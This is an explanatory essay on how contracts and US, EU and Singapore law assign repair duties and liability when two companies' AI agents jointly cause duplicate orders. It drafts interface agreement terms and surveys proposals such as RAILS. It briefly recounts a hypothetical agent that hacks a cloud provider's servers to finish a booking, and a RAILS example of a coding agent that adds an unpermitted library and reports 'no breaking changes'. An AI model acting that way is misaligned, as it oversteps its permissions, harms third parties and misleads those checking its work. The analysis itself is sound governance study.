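A contract that makes correction the first remedy comes close to imposing a duty to repair. But that remedy applies only when the work fails its specification, and A's agent and B's agent both meet theirs. Any agreement between A and B therefore has to count a failure in the link between the agents as a fault, even when both agents meet their specifications.

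### Two older templates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-47, a guide for organisations whose systems exchange information. The current edition, *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges* (Dempsey, Pillitteri and Regenscheid, 2021), covers planning, establishing, maintaining and ending an exchange. A joint team decides who does what, how to share costs, when to report incidents and how to review changes. It also checks whether the two sides' names for data are compatible. Riskier exchanges need more paperwork. Emailing low-impact information may need only an entry in a tracking system, while a direct connection that carries high-impact information may need several agreements. The first edition, *Security Guide for Interconnecting Information Technology Systems*, had organisations put the technical requirements in one document and their responsibilities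 in another.

Carmakers use a development interface agreement under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes how Ford applied the agreement to driver-assistance systems whose cameras, radars and brakes came from different suppliers. The carmaker and each supplier record who is responsible for each document, when they will exchange it and how closely the other side will review it. According to slides from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, each side must also name a safety manager.

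| | NIST SP 800-47 | ISO 26262 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect information that organisations share | Make a jointly developed vehicle system safe |
| People | A joint planning team | A safety manager on each side |
| Comparing the two sides | Are the names for data compatible? | Does the supplier's version of each requirement match the carmaker's? |
| After launch | The same guide covers upkeep and closure | A separate agreement covers operation and service |
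| Responsible for the whole | The organisations, jointly | The carmaker |

The review of matching requirements is the most useful part for A and B. They could have found the fault on paper by comparing "resend after 30 seconds" with "confirm within 45 seconds".

Neither template settles whether A or B must make the repair. According to Frese and colleagues, ISO 26262 leaves the companies to divide the technical work because it has to suit different projects. Slides from Automotive SPIN (2021) give the deeper reason that safety emerges from the system as a whole. The carmaker can decide what the standard leaves open because it is responsible for the whole vehicle, but A and B have nobody in that position. The NIST guide fits two independent organisations better, but it covers security, and a duplicate order involves no attacker or leaked data. Frese and colleagues report that their process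 succeeded in pilot projects, but they give no figures on whether it reduced faults.

### Scope, owners and meanings

The following terms adapt both templates to the duplicate orders. The numbers are invented. The support for the terms comes from argument and from practice in other industries, not from trials on AI agents.

1. *Scope.* This agreement covers orders, receipts and confirmations between A's buying agent and B's selling agent, in message format version 3. It includes how long each agent waits and how long it takes to reply.
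2. *Owners.* B owns the interface and must get its faults repaired. B names one engineer to do this. A names one engineer who can order changes to A's agent. Each engineer has a deputy.
3. *Meanings.* One purchase by A produces one order at B. A message that A's agent resends because it has received no confirmation is a repeat, not a purchase. A receipt means that a message has arrived, and a confirmation means that B accepts the order. If one purchase produces two orders, the interface has a fault, even if both agents meet their own specifications.

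Under Term 1, neither company can treat its timing as a private matter. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests a useful addition. Before signing, the parties can list each remaining assumption, who is responsible for it, the evidence for it and what they will do if it fails. A's list would include "B confirms within 30 seconds", and B's would include "every message is a new order".

Term 2 prevents a report from sitting in a sales inbox. A's engineer needs authority over A's agent because B can't edit that agent. Term 3 creates the duty to repair and establishes that A doesn't owe the price of the second order. Term 3 alone won't stop the duplicates, because B's agent still can't recognise a repeat.

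### Changes, tests and records

4. *Changes.* Each company gives ten working days' notice before it changes a timer, the message format or the model behind its agent. If its own supplier makes such a change, it tells the other company within one working day of finding out.
5. *Testing.* Before a change goes live, test copies of both agents complete 300 purchases, with confirmations delayed by up to 45 seconds. They must create exactly 300 orders.
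6. *Records.* Each company keeps signed, numbered records of every message for 12 months. It hands over the entries about a suspected fault within two working days.

Term 4 covers the case where B installs a slower model without thinking about A. It mentions suppliers because a company that rents a model may not control when the model changes. Term 5 prevents either company from testing only against a simulation of the other.

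Term 6 prevents an investigation from stalling because each side has only half the record. *Acting with AI* (2026), which considers how courts should assign fault for agents' actions, recommends a fuller log that includes the agent's tool calls and intermediate reasoning. A might refuse to share that much, since its agent's reasoning could reveal the highest price A would pay. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests that a trusted service could report on the work without handing over raw logs. A and B could exchange message records directly and show anything more sensitive to an independent expert.

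Each company must also be able to get its own logs. If A's supplier won't release them, A will break term 6 the first time B asks for them.

### Deadlines, costs and caps

7. *Deadlines.* B acknowledges a reported fault within one working day, contains it within three and repairs it permanently within 60 days. If the repair needs a change to A's agent, A makes that change by the same date.
8. *Costs.* A and B split the cost of a repair in proportion to the losses it will save each of them over a year. Neither has to pay its share until the repair passes the test in term 5.
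9. *Late repairs.* After the deadline, B pays $30 for each new duplicate, $15 to A and $15 to the carrier, up to $72,000 a year. If A caused the delay, A instead pays B's and the carrier's losses, up to the same limit. The limit applies to these payments and doesn't end the duty to repair.

Containment is a temporary measure that stops the harm without removing its cause. For example, B's staff could hold any order from A that matches another placed in the previous two minutes until someone has checked it. Without containment, 60 days of duplicates would cost about $16,000. The deadline for the permanent fix matters too, because a manual check that works well enough can easily stay in place for years.

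Under Term 8, the companies don't have to negotiate over each repair. A bears 60% of their shared losses and B bears 40%, so A would pay $18,000 of B's $30,000 repair and B would pay $12,000. In the first year, each would save twice what it spent. B has less reason to keep the bill down when A pays most of it, so A should be able to challenge B's quote through the dispute procedure.

The cap in term 9 equals everything A and the carrier would lose in a year. At 200 duplicates a month, late payments cost B $6,000 a month, so a cap of $5,000 would run out after about 25 days. The wording also matters, because if B could count its own engineering costs towards the cap, it could spend $72,000 on repairs that didn't work and then owe nothing for the duplicates.

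### Stopping, disagreeing and leaving

10. *Suspension.* Either company may stop new orders at once if it finds more than 30 duplicates in a day. It tells the other within an hour, and B fulfils the genuine orders it has already confirmed. The link reopens when the fault is contained.
11. *Disputes.* If the engineers disagree about a repair or its price, an independent engineer whom both companies chose at signing decides within ten working days. Both companies carry out the decision and may argue about money afterwards.
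12. *Leaving.* A company that replaces its agent or supplier gives 30 days' notice. It keeps the old agent available until the new one passes the test in term 5. If the link closes, both companies keep their records for 12 months and still owe any payments for past faults.

The duplicates currently average about nine per working day, so 30 in a day would mean the fault was getting much worse. The threshold prevents B from using a minor fault as an excuse to shut A out. The NIST guide makes a similar distinction between an orderly closure that avoids disrupting the other side and an immediate closure in an emergency.

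Term 11 breaks the deadlock that arises when both logs are accurate. It also separates the choice of repair from the argument about who should have paid, which can take much longer. Tomašev and colleagues propose a stronger mechanism in which the agent doing the work leaves a deposit and a customer who challenges the result must match it. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. Deposits discourage frivolous complaints, but they also favour whichever company can more easily afford them.

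Term 12 covers suppliers that leave voluntarily. A bankrupt supplier may give no notice, so each company should keep its own copies of the test cases and open repair requests. Tomašev and colleagues suggest naming a backup agent that takes over automatically if the first agent misses a deadline. The backup would have to pass the same joint test, or the duplicates could return.

### A firebreak in a three-company chain

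So far the agreement has covered only A and B. Suppose B holds no stock and its agent passes each order to an agent at C, a warehouse company. A has a contract with B, and B has one with C, but A and C have none.

Tomašev and colleagues would make each company answer to the one above it for the whole task. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C's mistake costs A money, then A claims from B and B claims from C. Monitoring works the same way. B checks C's work and signs a report, and A checks that B has done so.

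In a long chain, the person who gave the original instruction can't reasonably audit every company further down. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose a "liability firebreak", a point set in advance by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens downstream or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. In practice, the agent's owner would have to accept the liability and be able to pay. The proposal is conceptual and untested.

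If the timing fault is instead between B and C, B's agent resends a dispatch instruction after 30 seconds and C's agent treats it as a new one, so A orders once and receives two deliveries. With a firebreak at B, B has to compensate A and can't refer A to C. B controls one end of the faulty link, so it can make its agent wait longer, and it has a reason to do so if the compensation exceeds the cost of the change. But if the best repair is at C, B needs an interface agreement with C to demand it, because the firebreak gives B no such right.

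B's promise to answer for failures downstream doesn't cover a fault between A and B. If A's agent sends an order twice, B's agent accepts both, and C dispatches both correctly, nothing downstream has failed. B's agent also wouldn't stop to ask for new authority, because the second order looks like any other.

### Linked obligations in RAILS

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, propose a signed, machine-readable contract for each task that one agent gives another. They call it an obligation. It specifies the task, the conditions for accepting the work and the weakest evidence that the parties will rely on. After the work, several checkers compare the evidence with the obligation, and the system combines their findings into a decision about payment. An agent that passes on part of its work signs a new obligation with the next agent, so every link has its own record and its own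 decision.

In their example, a logistics agent is allowed to book freight up to a fee ceiling. It gives the job to a broker's agent, which passes the booking to a carrier's agent, and the carrier's agent agrees to fees above the ceiling. With separate obligations, an investigator can tell whether the carrier's agent ignored a ceiling it had accepted or the broker's agent never passed it on.

RAILS handles the fault between B and C fairly well. A's obligation with B required one delivery, but A received two, so B fails that check. C passes because it received two signed instructions and carried out both. The payment decision then puts the cost on B, which gives B a reason to find the fault, even though B's and C's settings together caused it.

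When the fault is between A and B, each link has two signed obligations. Each obligation requires one delivery, and all four pass. The fault is that the second purchase should not exist, and no obligation covers that. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge a related limit in their system, which can't detect when an agent has written the wrong instruction into an obligation. To catch the duplicates, A and B would need a rule that applies across the individual obligations, such as term 3.

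RAILS is more useful once somebody has ordered a repair. In its main worked example, a company hires a coding agent to fix a fault that charges customers twice when a message repeats within five seconds. The fee is $1,500, the agent's side puts down a $500 deposit, and either party has 24 hours to appeal. The agent fixes the fault but adds a software library without the required permission. It reports "no breaking changes", and a language model acting as a checker accepts this claim. The system ignores the checker's vote because that vote relied on the agent's own report. It releases $1,300 of the fee and holds back $200 for removing the library. B could hire a contractor to build its new receipts on similar terms.

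de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan also tested nine language models as checkers on 180 invented cases. When defective work had only the agent's own report to support it, the models approved between none and 96.7% of it. The four models that approved none also approved only 42% to 50% of good work. RAILS approved no defective work, but this follows from its rules, which refuse to release payment on such weak evidence. The tests involved no live transactions. They still give A a reason to insist on the logs from the joint test before paying for a repair, and not to rely on a message from B's agent that the fault has gone.

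### People who have signed nothing

The carrier isn't a party to the agreement. Under term 9, it should receive $15 for each late duplicate, but in many legal systems it can't sue on a contract it didn't sign unless the contract or a statute gives it that right. A could sue instead, but would gain little. The simplest solution is to make the carrier a party.

Harm to people whom nobody can identify in advance is harder to cover. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that when a contract doesn't cover harm to a stranger, any remedy must come from the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. It also reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, left open how a contract's division of responsibility affects claims, in negligence or for the acts of an agent, when several AI agents cause harm together. A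 contract also can't remove duties that a statute imposes.

A contract may also leave the weaker party with the risk. If A were a small shop and B a large platform, B could offer to cap its liability at $100 and refuse to negotiate. Clifford Chance expects customers to win higher caps and audit rights mainly in valuable or custom deals, and warns that they may not be able to negotiate these terms for off-the-shelf tools. Tomašev and colleagues argue that contracts should protect both sides, with compensation for cancelled work and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events, but a powerful company has little reason to agree. In practice, A can protect itself by restricting its own agent, as Clifford Chance recommends when contracts offer little cover. For example, A could require a clerk's approval before its agent resends any order.

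Other companies may have no contract at all. An agent that finds a seller in a directory and buys within seconds can't first name engineers and run 300 test purchases. A marketplace can solve this by making every company accept a rulebook before its agent may trade. This is the shared framework that Reid and colleagues call federated governance. A rulebook for the duplicate orders might contain four rules:

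- Every order carries an order number, and the marketplace rejects a second order with the same number.
- Sellers send a receipt within five seconds.
- Each member leaves a $5,000 deposit. The marketplace uses it to compensate others if the member misses a repair deadline.
- Members can't weaken these rules in a private deal.

The first rule prevents duplicates only if buyers keep the same number when they resend, so the marketplace has to test for that before it admits an agent. The last rule resembles a safeguard in RAILS, where marketplaces publish contract templates with minimum standards of evidence that members can't lower. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents may need insurance or a bond before certification. A deposit would burden small sellers, so the marketplace might base it on the size of their orders.

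Outside a marketplace, carmakers' suppliers offer a partial model. Semiconductor Engineering describes chip components that suppliers develop as a "Safety Element out of Context", without fully knowing where a customer will use them. The owner of an agent built to trade with strangers is in a similar position, and could publish the agent's assumptions, such as "resends after 30 seconds" or "treats every message as a new order", for other agents to check before buying. That would let A's agent avoid B's, but it would not oblige either company to repair the mismatch.

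## What the law requires of the integrator and the other suppliers

When A and B have no interface agreement, or a fault harms someone who never signed one, the law decides what each company owes. Most of this law is about who must pay. A few recent European rules also require a company to repair a fault, but none of them clearly covers the duplicate orders. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for goods, ordinary software or bank payments, so applying them to AI agents mostly means interpreting the texts, with few decided cases as a guide.

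### The case for making the integrator pay

A and B connected their agents without help. Suppose A had instead paid an integrator, D, to choose a selling agent and link it to A's. If duplicates then appeared, there would be a good case for making D pay. D chose the combination that put A's 30-second timer together with B's 45-second confirmations. D could have tested the two agents together before handing them over, and could also have insisted on a change to either one as a condition of the deal. Making D pay would also give the carrier one company to sue, and the carrier would not first have to work out whose timer was wrong.

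This applies Calabresi's reasoning about the cheapest cost avoider to the company that assembles the parts. The argument is weaker once D's team has left, as is the argument for making an integrator the interface owner.

American courts reached a similar position for physical goods, known as the component parts doctrine. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), an influential summary of American law, the supplier of a part is liable if the part itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it plays a substantial role in designing the part into the finished product, the combination makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Otherwise the assembler is responsible for the combination, because a company that sells sound valves to a thousand factories can't inspect every machine that uses them.

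If both agents were sound, D would therefore be liable for the link. B would share the liability only if its engineers had helped to design it, for example by advising D on how long A's agent should wait. This rule gives suppliers a reason to stay out of integration work, even though B's engineers would have prevented the fault by mentioning the 45 seconds. The carrier probably couldn't use the doctrine anyway, because American courts generally reject product liability claims for purely financial losses.

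### When an agent chooses the parts

In a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan argues that the doctrine assumes fixed parts that somebody chose in advance. A coordinating agent can divide a request into subtasks and hand them to other companies' agents while it is running, so no person chose the combination. A court would have to decide whether the coordinating agent's developer "assembled" a product from parts it never specified. The rules that make employers liable for their employees' acts are similarly hard to apply, because they depend on someone having authorised the act, and a company may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Srinivasan argues from doctrine and cites no case in which a court has faced the problem.

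The problem may be smaller than it looks, because a developer that never chose B's agent still decided how its own agent would choose sellers, including which directory it searches and what it checks before buying. The developer could have limited its agent to sellers that had passed a joint test.

American courts have also dealt with parts that somebody else adds after the sale. *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) concerned ship equipment that needed asbestos parts, which the equipment's manufacturers had not supplied. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. By analogy, the developer of an agent that can't work without other companies' agents might have to warn users about dangerous combinations.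 But the ruling covers only maritime law, and it doesn't require the manufacturer to repair anything.

### Three ways to divide the loss

Srinivasan wants legislators to settle who pays when agents combine without a human decision, and lists three possible rules:

- *Joint and several liability.* The injured party can claim the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. A party that pays everything can then claim the others' shares from them, which lawyers call contribution.
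- *Proportional fault.* Each party pays only its own share.
- *A rebuttable presumption.* The developer of the orchestrating agent, the one that selects and instructs the others, bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

The carrier's loss of $36,000 a year shows how the rules differ. The example assumes that the carrier can claim for lost money and that a court would put 60% of the fault on A and 40% on B. It also assumes that A built its own agent, that A's agent counts as the orchestrating agent because it chose B's agent, and that the presumption would put the carrier's whole loss on A.

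| Rule | Carrier recovers | Carrier recovers if A is bankrupt | A's yearly cost, including its own losses | B's yearly cost, including its own losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $36,000 | $36,000, all from B | $57,600 | $38,400 |
| Proportional fault | $36,000 | $14,400 | $57,600 | $38,400 |
| Presumption against A | $36,000 | Nothing, unless it proves B's fault | $72,000 | $24,000 |

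As long as both companies can pay, joint and several liability and proportional fault cost them the same. Under either rule, each company's yearly cost exceeds the cost of its repair, so each again has a reason to make the repair and a reason to wait for the other to act. The rules differ when one company is bankrupt or impossible to find, which is more likely when agents meet through an open directory. B then pays the missing share under joint and several liability, while the carrier bears it under proportional fault. California mixes the two rules by making defendants who share the fault jointly liable for a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but liable only for their own shares of the damages for pain and suffering.

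Both rules apply only if somebody is liable. If a court finds that neither A nor B was careless, the carrier gets nothing and the companies have no new reason to repair the link. The presumption avoids this because one company is presumed liable before anyone has proved fault. Here that company is A, whose repair is more expensive, but A could still pay B to make the cheaper one.

If A rents its agent, the presumption falls on the supplier that developed it. The supplier loses nothing from the duplicates, so it would owe only the carrier's $36,000. If the repair would cost $50,000, the supplier has no reason to make it within the year unless other claims arrive.

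Srinivasan would also require a log of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity for each agent, because a court can't divide fault without evidence. This evidence matters most under proportional fault, because under joint and several liability the carrier could collect its money first and A and B could dispute their shares afterward.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. When three companies' systems interact, all three lose this defence on the statute's wording, though Srinivasan objects that the statute doesn't specify which company does. The statute also doesn't settle which of the three rules applies. The larger gap is that a defendant can still present evidence about causation and other parties' fault, so A can still blame B.

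### Product liability in Europe

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud, as a product. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A company that builds an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

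Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. Financial loss alone doesn't qualify. A, B and the carrier would therefore recover nothing for the duplicate orders.

The result changes if the same fault hurts someone. Suppose A makes a home medicine dispenser whose agent orders refills, and B runs an online pharmacy. B confirms an order late, so A's agent orders again. The dispenser loads both refills, and a patient takes a double dose.

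A can't avoid liability by showing that the dispenser met its specification. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it, including connected ones. Pharmacies sometimes reply slowly, so a dispenser that doubles the dose when this happens is probably defective. B's agent may also be defective because it treats every message as a new order. The directive could therefore make both companies liable for a fault in the link between their products.

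Whether A is also liable for defects in B's agent depends on control. The maker of a product is liable for a defective component if the component was integrated into the product, or connected to it, within the maker's control. A digital service counts as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without the service. A has control if it makes the connection or consents to it, but it doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending brands or failing to forbid them. A is therefore liable for defects in B's agent if it sells the dispenser with B's pharmacy already set up, but probably not if the patient finds B independently.

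The text doesn't settle what happens when the dispenser's agent chooses the pharmacy, but the patient seems to have a better argument than A. A's lawyers could argue that A only made the connection possible. The patient's lawyers could reply that A's own software made the connection. They could also cite a recital (part of the directive's explanatory introduction) under which a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

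When several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the whole amount from any of them, and no contract can limit that claim. The company that pays can pursue the others under national law. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient has to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. If a defendant fails to disclose required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

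The directive lets the patient sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. This largely avoids a common objection to integrator liability, that suppliers will take less care if somebody else pays. The component's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the integrator's instructions.

The integrator can also protect a small software supplier by agreeing in their contract not to recover money from it. Suppose a firm of ten people writes the dispenser's ordering module and A signs such a waiver. If a defect in the module injures a patient and A pays $80,000, A can't recover any of it from the firm. The firm therefore has less reason to be careful, but it still has some, because the patient could have sued it directly.

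The directive requires payment rather than repair, and a recital confirms that it creates no obligation to provide updates. It can still make a manufacturer pay for neglecting them. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it still controlled the product and the defect was the lack of an update needed for safety.

### Making one company pay first

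EU payment law puts refunding the victim ahead of settling which company is responsible. Under the second Payment Services Directive (2015), a customer can pay from a bank account through another company's app. If an unauthorised payment leaves the account, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, even if the payment went through the app. If the app's provider is responsible, it must compensate the bank. The provider has to prove that, within its own part of the process, the payment was authenticated, correctly recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. These rules apply even if the bank and the provider have no contract with each other.

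This avoids part of the deadlock between A and B, because the customer has the money back while the companies compare logs. If the app's provider proves that its part worked, the bank bears the loss, even if nobody can explain the failure. The rule doesn't require the bank to repair anything, but a bank that refunds customers for the same fault every month has a reason to find the cause. It is less clear how the rule applies to AI agents, because a customer who authorised an agent to make purchases may also have authorised its mistakes.

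*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), considers a similar arrangement for AI agents. It reports the views of a working group of more than 20 people from the country's legal community and makes no specific policy recommendations.

The group tested its ideas on an invented case. Alice tells her assistant agent to book a class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a document stored by a cloud company, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the company's servers, disrupts its service further and exposes strangers' personal data.

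The group first considered fault-based liability, and asked what each party controlled and what it could reasonably have done. For example, the model's developer could have trained the model to follow instructions, and the company that sold the assistant could have tested it and added human approvals. But a court might find that the seller was too distant from the strangers to owe them a duty of care, or that nobody could have foreseen this type of harm. And if everyone had taken reasonable care, the victims would get nothing. The same could happen with the duplicate orders, since neither company was obviously careless.

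Some members argued that everyone already knows agents can behave unexpectedly. On this view, a court might treat anyone who develops, deploys or uses an agent as having foreseen that risk and accepted liability for it. The group also asked whether companies should protect their systems from agents that use them. That question matters for B, which may have designed its selling agent for human buyers.

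The alternative was strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. Under one version, victims could claim from any company in a defined set, such as the model's developer, the system's provider and the company that deployed it. The companies would divide the cost, partly according to how much each controlled. Because dividing it could take a long time, the law could name one company to pay first and recover from the others later. The group thought it would be hard to choose that company.

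Members raised two main objections. One was that strict liability might have no practical limit. A faulty timer in a popular buying agent could affect thousands of sellers, and a company might stay out of the market if it were liable to all of them. The other was that companies that test their agents would be just as liable as companies that don't. Some members replied that careful companies also chose to release something unpredictable.

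The group discussed limiting the liability to high-risk uses or to consumers, capping the amount, or ending it one or two "hops" from the company. A one-hop limit would make A's supplier liable for harm to B but perhaps not for harm to the carrier, the only one without a contract. The EU directive allows no financial cap, but it covers only certain kinds of damage, and liability normally expires after ten years.

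IMDA also recounts *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute between companies whose software traded automatically. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led one company's algorithm to sell at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to treat the trades as a mistake that could be undone. Because the software was deterministic, meaning it followed fixed rules, the majority asked what its programmer had known when writing it. The programmer had not known of any mistake. A dissenting judge asked instead whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the prices as an error.

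If a court applied the majority's approach to the duplicate orders, A might have to pay for the second order, because B's programmers didn't know that A's agent resends messages. It is unclear whether the approach extends to agents that don't follow fixed rules. The ruling is still a good reason to define in the contract what counts as a repeat order, as term 3 of the interface agreement does.

### When European law orders a repair

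The EU's AI Act imposes a direct duty to repair only for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system and supplies it under its own name. Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, the companies using the system. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

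An interface fault could trigger this duty, because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors caused by interaction with other systems.

Suppose an employer connects two companies' agents. One turns applicants' CVs into data and leaves the "current job" field empty for anyone on parental leave. The other scores the applicants and treats an empty field as unemployment. Both agents meet their specifications, but together they reject applicants on parental leave.

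The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, make it harder for the employer and its suppliers to argue that they should assess each agent separately and that the agent that reads CVs does only clerical work. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Another firm, Freshfields, says this includes agents that coordinate their actions, and that a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into modules. There is an exception for truly separable parts that do only procedural or preparatory work, but the CV agent might not qualify because its empty fields affect the scores.

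The draft isn't binding. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The draft covers only whether a system is high-risk, not which of the three companies must repair the hiring system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

The European Commission's *Article 25* partly answers the question of who must fix a failure. A company becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that built its hiring system from two general-purpose agents could therefore become the provider and have to repair it.

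The agents' makers might have legal duties too. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them.

### What an integrator can demand from its suppliers

An employer with a duty to repair the hiring system may have no access to either agent's workings, and integrators can reasonably object to being responsible for software they can't inspect or change. Article 25 addresses part of this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. If a company becomes the provider by changing someone else's system, the original provider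 must share technical documents and known failure modes, and allow access for testing.

With these rights, the employer could ask what an empty field means and test both agents on the same set of CVs. But Article 25 doesn't require the supplier to change its agent, so the employer still needs a contract that does. The article also exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from having to make the agreement it requires of other suppliers, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. An original provider that clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to help a company that turns its system into a high-risk one. A small employer may also struggle to negotiate useful terms with a large supplier, though the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms.

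CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. An agent that finds a supplier while it is running may have no time to negotiate a written agreement. A developer could limit its agent to suppliers that have already signed one, but the agent would then have fewer suppliers to choose from.

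These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 because technical standards and national oversight were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 20 and 25.

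### Repairing a component that somebody else made

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to a repair duty that crosses company boundaries. Article 13 applies from 11 December 2027 to manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must deal with it and report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation with them. This applies to open-source components too. (Article 14 covers reports to the authorities.)

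The integrator therefore can't leave its customers exposed while it waits for the supplier. The supplier's other customers may also benefit from the fix, but Article 13 doesn't require the maintainer of an open-source component to accept it.

The main limit is that this rule covers only vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. An ordinary timing fault doesn't qualify, but it might if a hostile seller could delay its confirmations on purpose to make A's agent buy everything twice. In that case, if A had bought its agent as a software product, the agent's manufacturer would have to repair the fault. The manufacturer wouldn't have to tell B under this rule, because B's agent isn't a component of A's.

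The table separates the rules that order a repair from those that order payment.

| Rule | Orders a repair? | Orders payment? | Covers the duplicate orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US component parts doctrine | No | Yes | Probably not, because the companies lost only money |
| California's AB 316 | No | No, but it removes a defence | Only if someone sues on other grounds |
| EU product liability directive | No | Yes | No, because nobody was injured |
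| EU payment law | No | Yes | No, because the fault is in orders, not payments |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Yes | No | No, because buying goods is not a high-risk use |
| AI Act, Article 25 | No, but it requires suppliers to cooperate | No | No, for the same reason |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 | Yes | No | Only if an attacker could exploit the fault |

### Harm that nobody can trace

Some victims will know that a group of connected products harmed them but not which one was responsible. In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed a rule for them in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. If several companies cooperate to provide parts of a "commercial and technological unit", and the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that creates liability, all the companies should be jointly and severally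 liable, even if the victim can't identify the part.

Whether products form such a unit depends partly on whether the companies market them together, how much the products depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. The group's example is a smart home whose burglar alarm fails to alert the police. The alarm, the home system and the software platform come from companies with detailed contracts about how their products work together. A homeowner who can't tell which product failed can sue all three companies.

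A and B would probably not form a unit, because they don't market their agents together and A's agent buys from many sellers. The carrier would also have to show that at least one agent caused the loss in a way that creates liability, which is difficult if both worked as specified. The proposal helps more when one part was faulty and nobody knows which than when the fault exists only in the combination. It is still only a proposal, so courts have not yet applied it.

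Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner address faults that arise from combining systems more directly in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They argue that when many interconnected systems cause harm and nobody can attribute it to one of them, the law should stop looking for a responsible company and instead compensate the victims from a collective fund paid for by the industry.

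A fund would protect the carrier, but it could leave the fault in place. If a fund covered the carriers' losses of $720,000 a year across the 20 pairs of companies that share the same protocol, and all 40 companies contributed equally, each would pay $18,000 a year. If B repaired its own link for $30,000, the fund would save $36,000 a year, but B's contribution would fall by only $900. B would also avoid the $24,000 a year it loses to duplicates, but the combined saving of $24,900 would not cover the repair within a year.

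The fund itself would have a much stronger reason to act, because the $90,000 protocol change would save it $720,000 a year. If it had the power to pay for repairs, it could solve a problem that none of its members would solve alone.

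## Shared duties after an incident

The interface agreement sets deadlines for reporting and repairing a fault, but the engineers at both companies also need to agree on the order of the work, because an early step can interfere with a later one. If A's engineer lengthens the timer before anyone has saved the logs and settings, the duplicates may stop, but nobody will be able to show why they happened.

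Reid and colleagues recommend that companies sharing an environment agree on a joint response plan before an incident. They describe the plan for data leaks and add a rule that participants must share incident reports. A failure that began between two organisations may surface in only one, and without shared reports the other may never learn of it.

The nine steps below extend that plan to any fault between two companies' agents. They draw on the terms A and B have agreed to and on practice in other industries. Nobody has tried the full sequence on AI agents.

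1. *Contain the link.* Close it, or have a person check each message, without changing either agent.
2. *Notify the other owners.* Include companies that only bear losses, such as the carrier.
3. *Preserve records.* Stop automatic deletion, and save the logs, settings and exact version of each agent.
4. *Appoint one lead investigator.* Give that person access to both companies' records.
5. *Join the evidence.* Match the signed records into one sequence of events.
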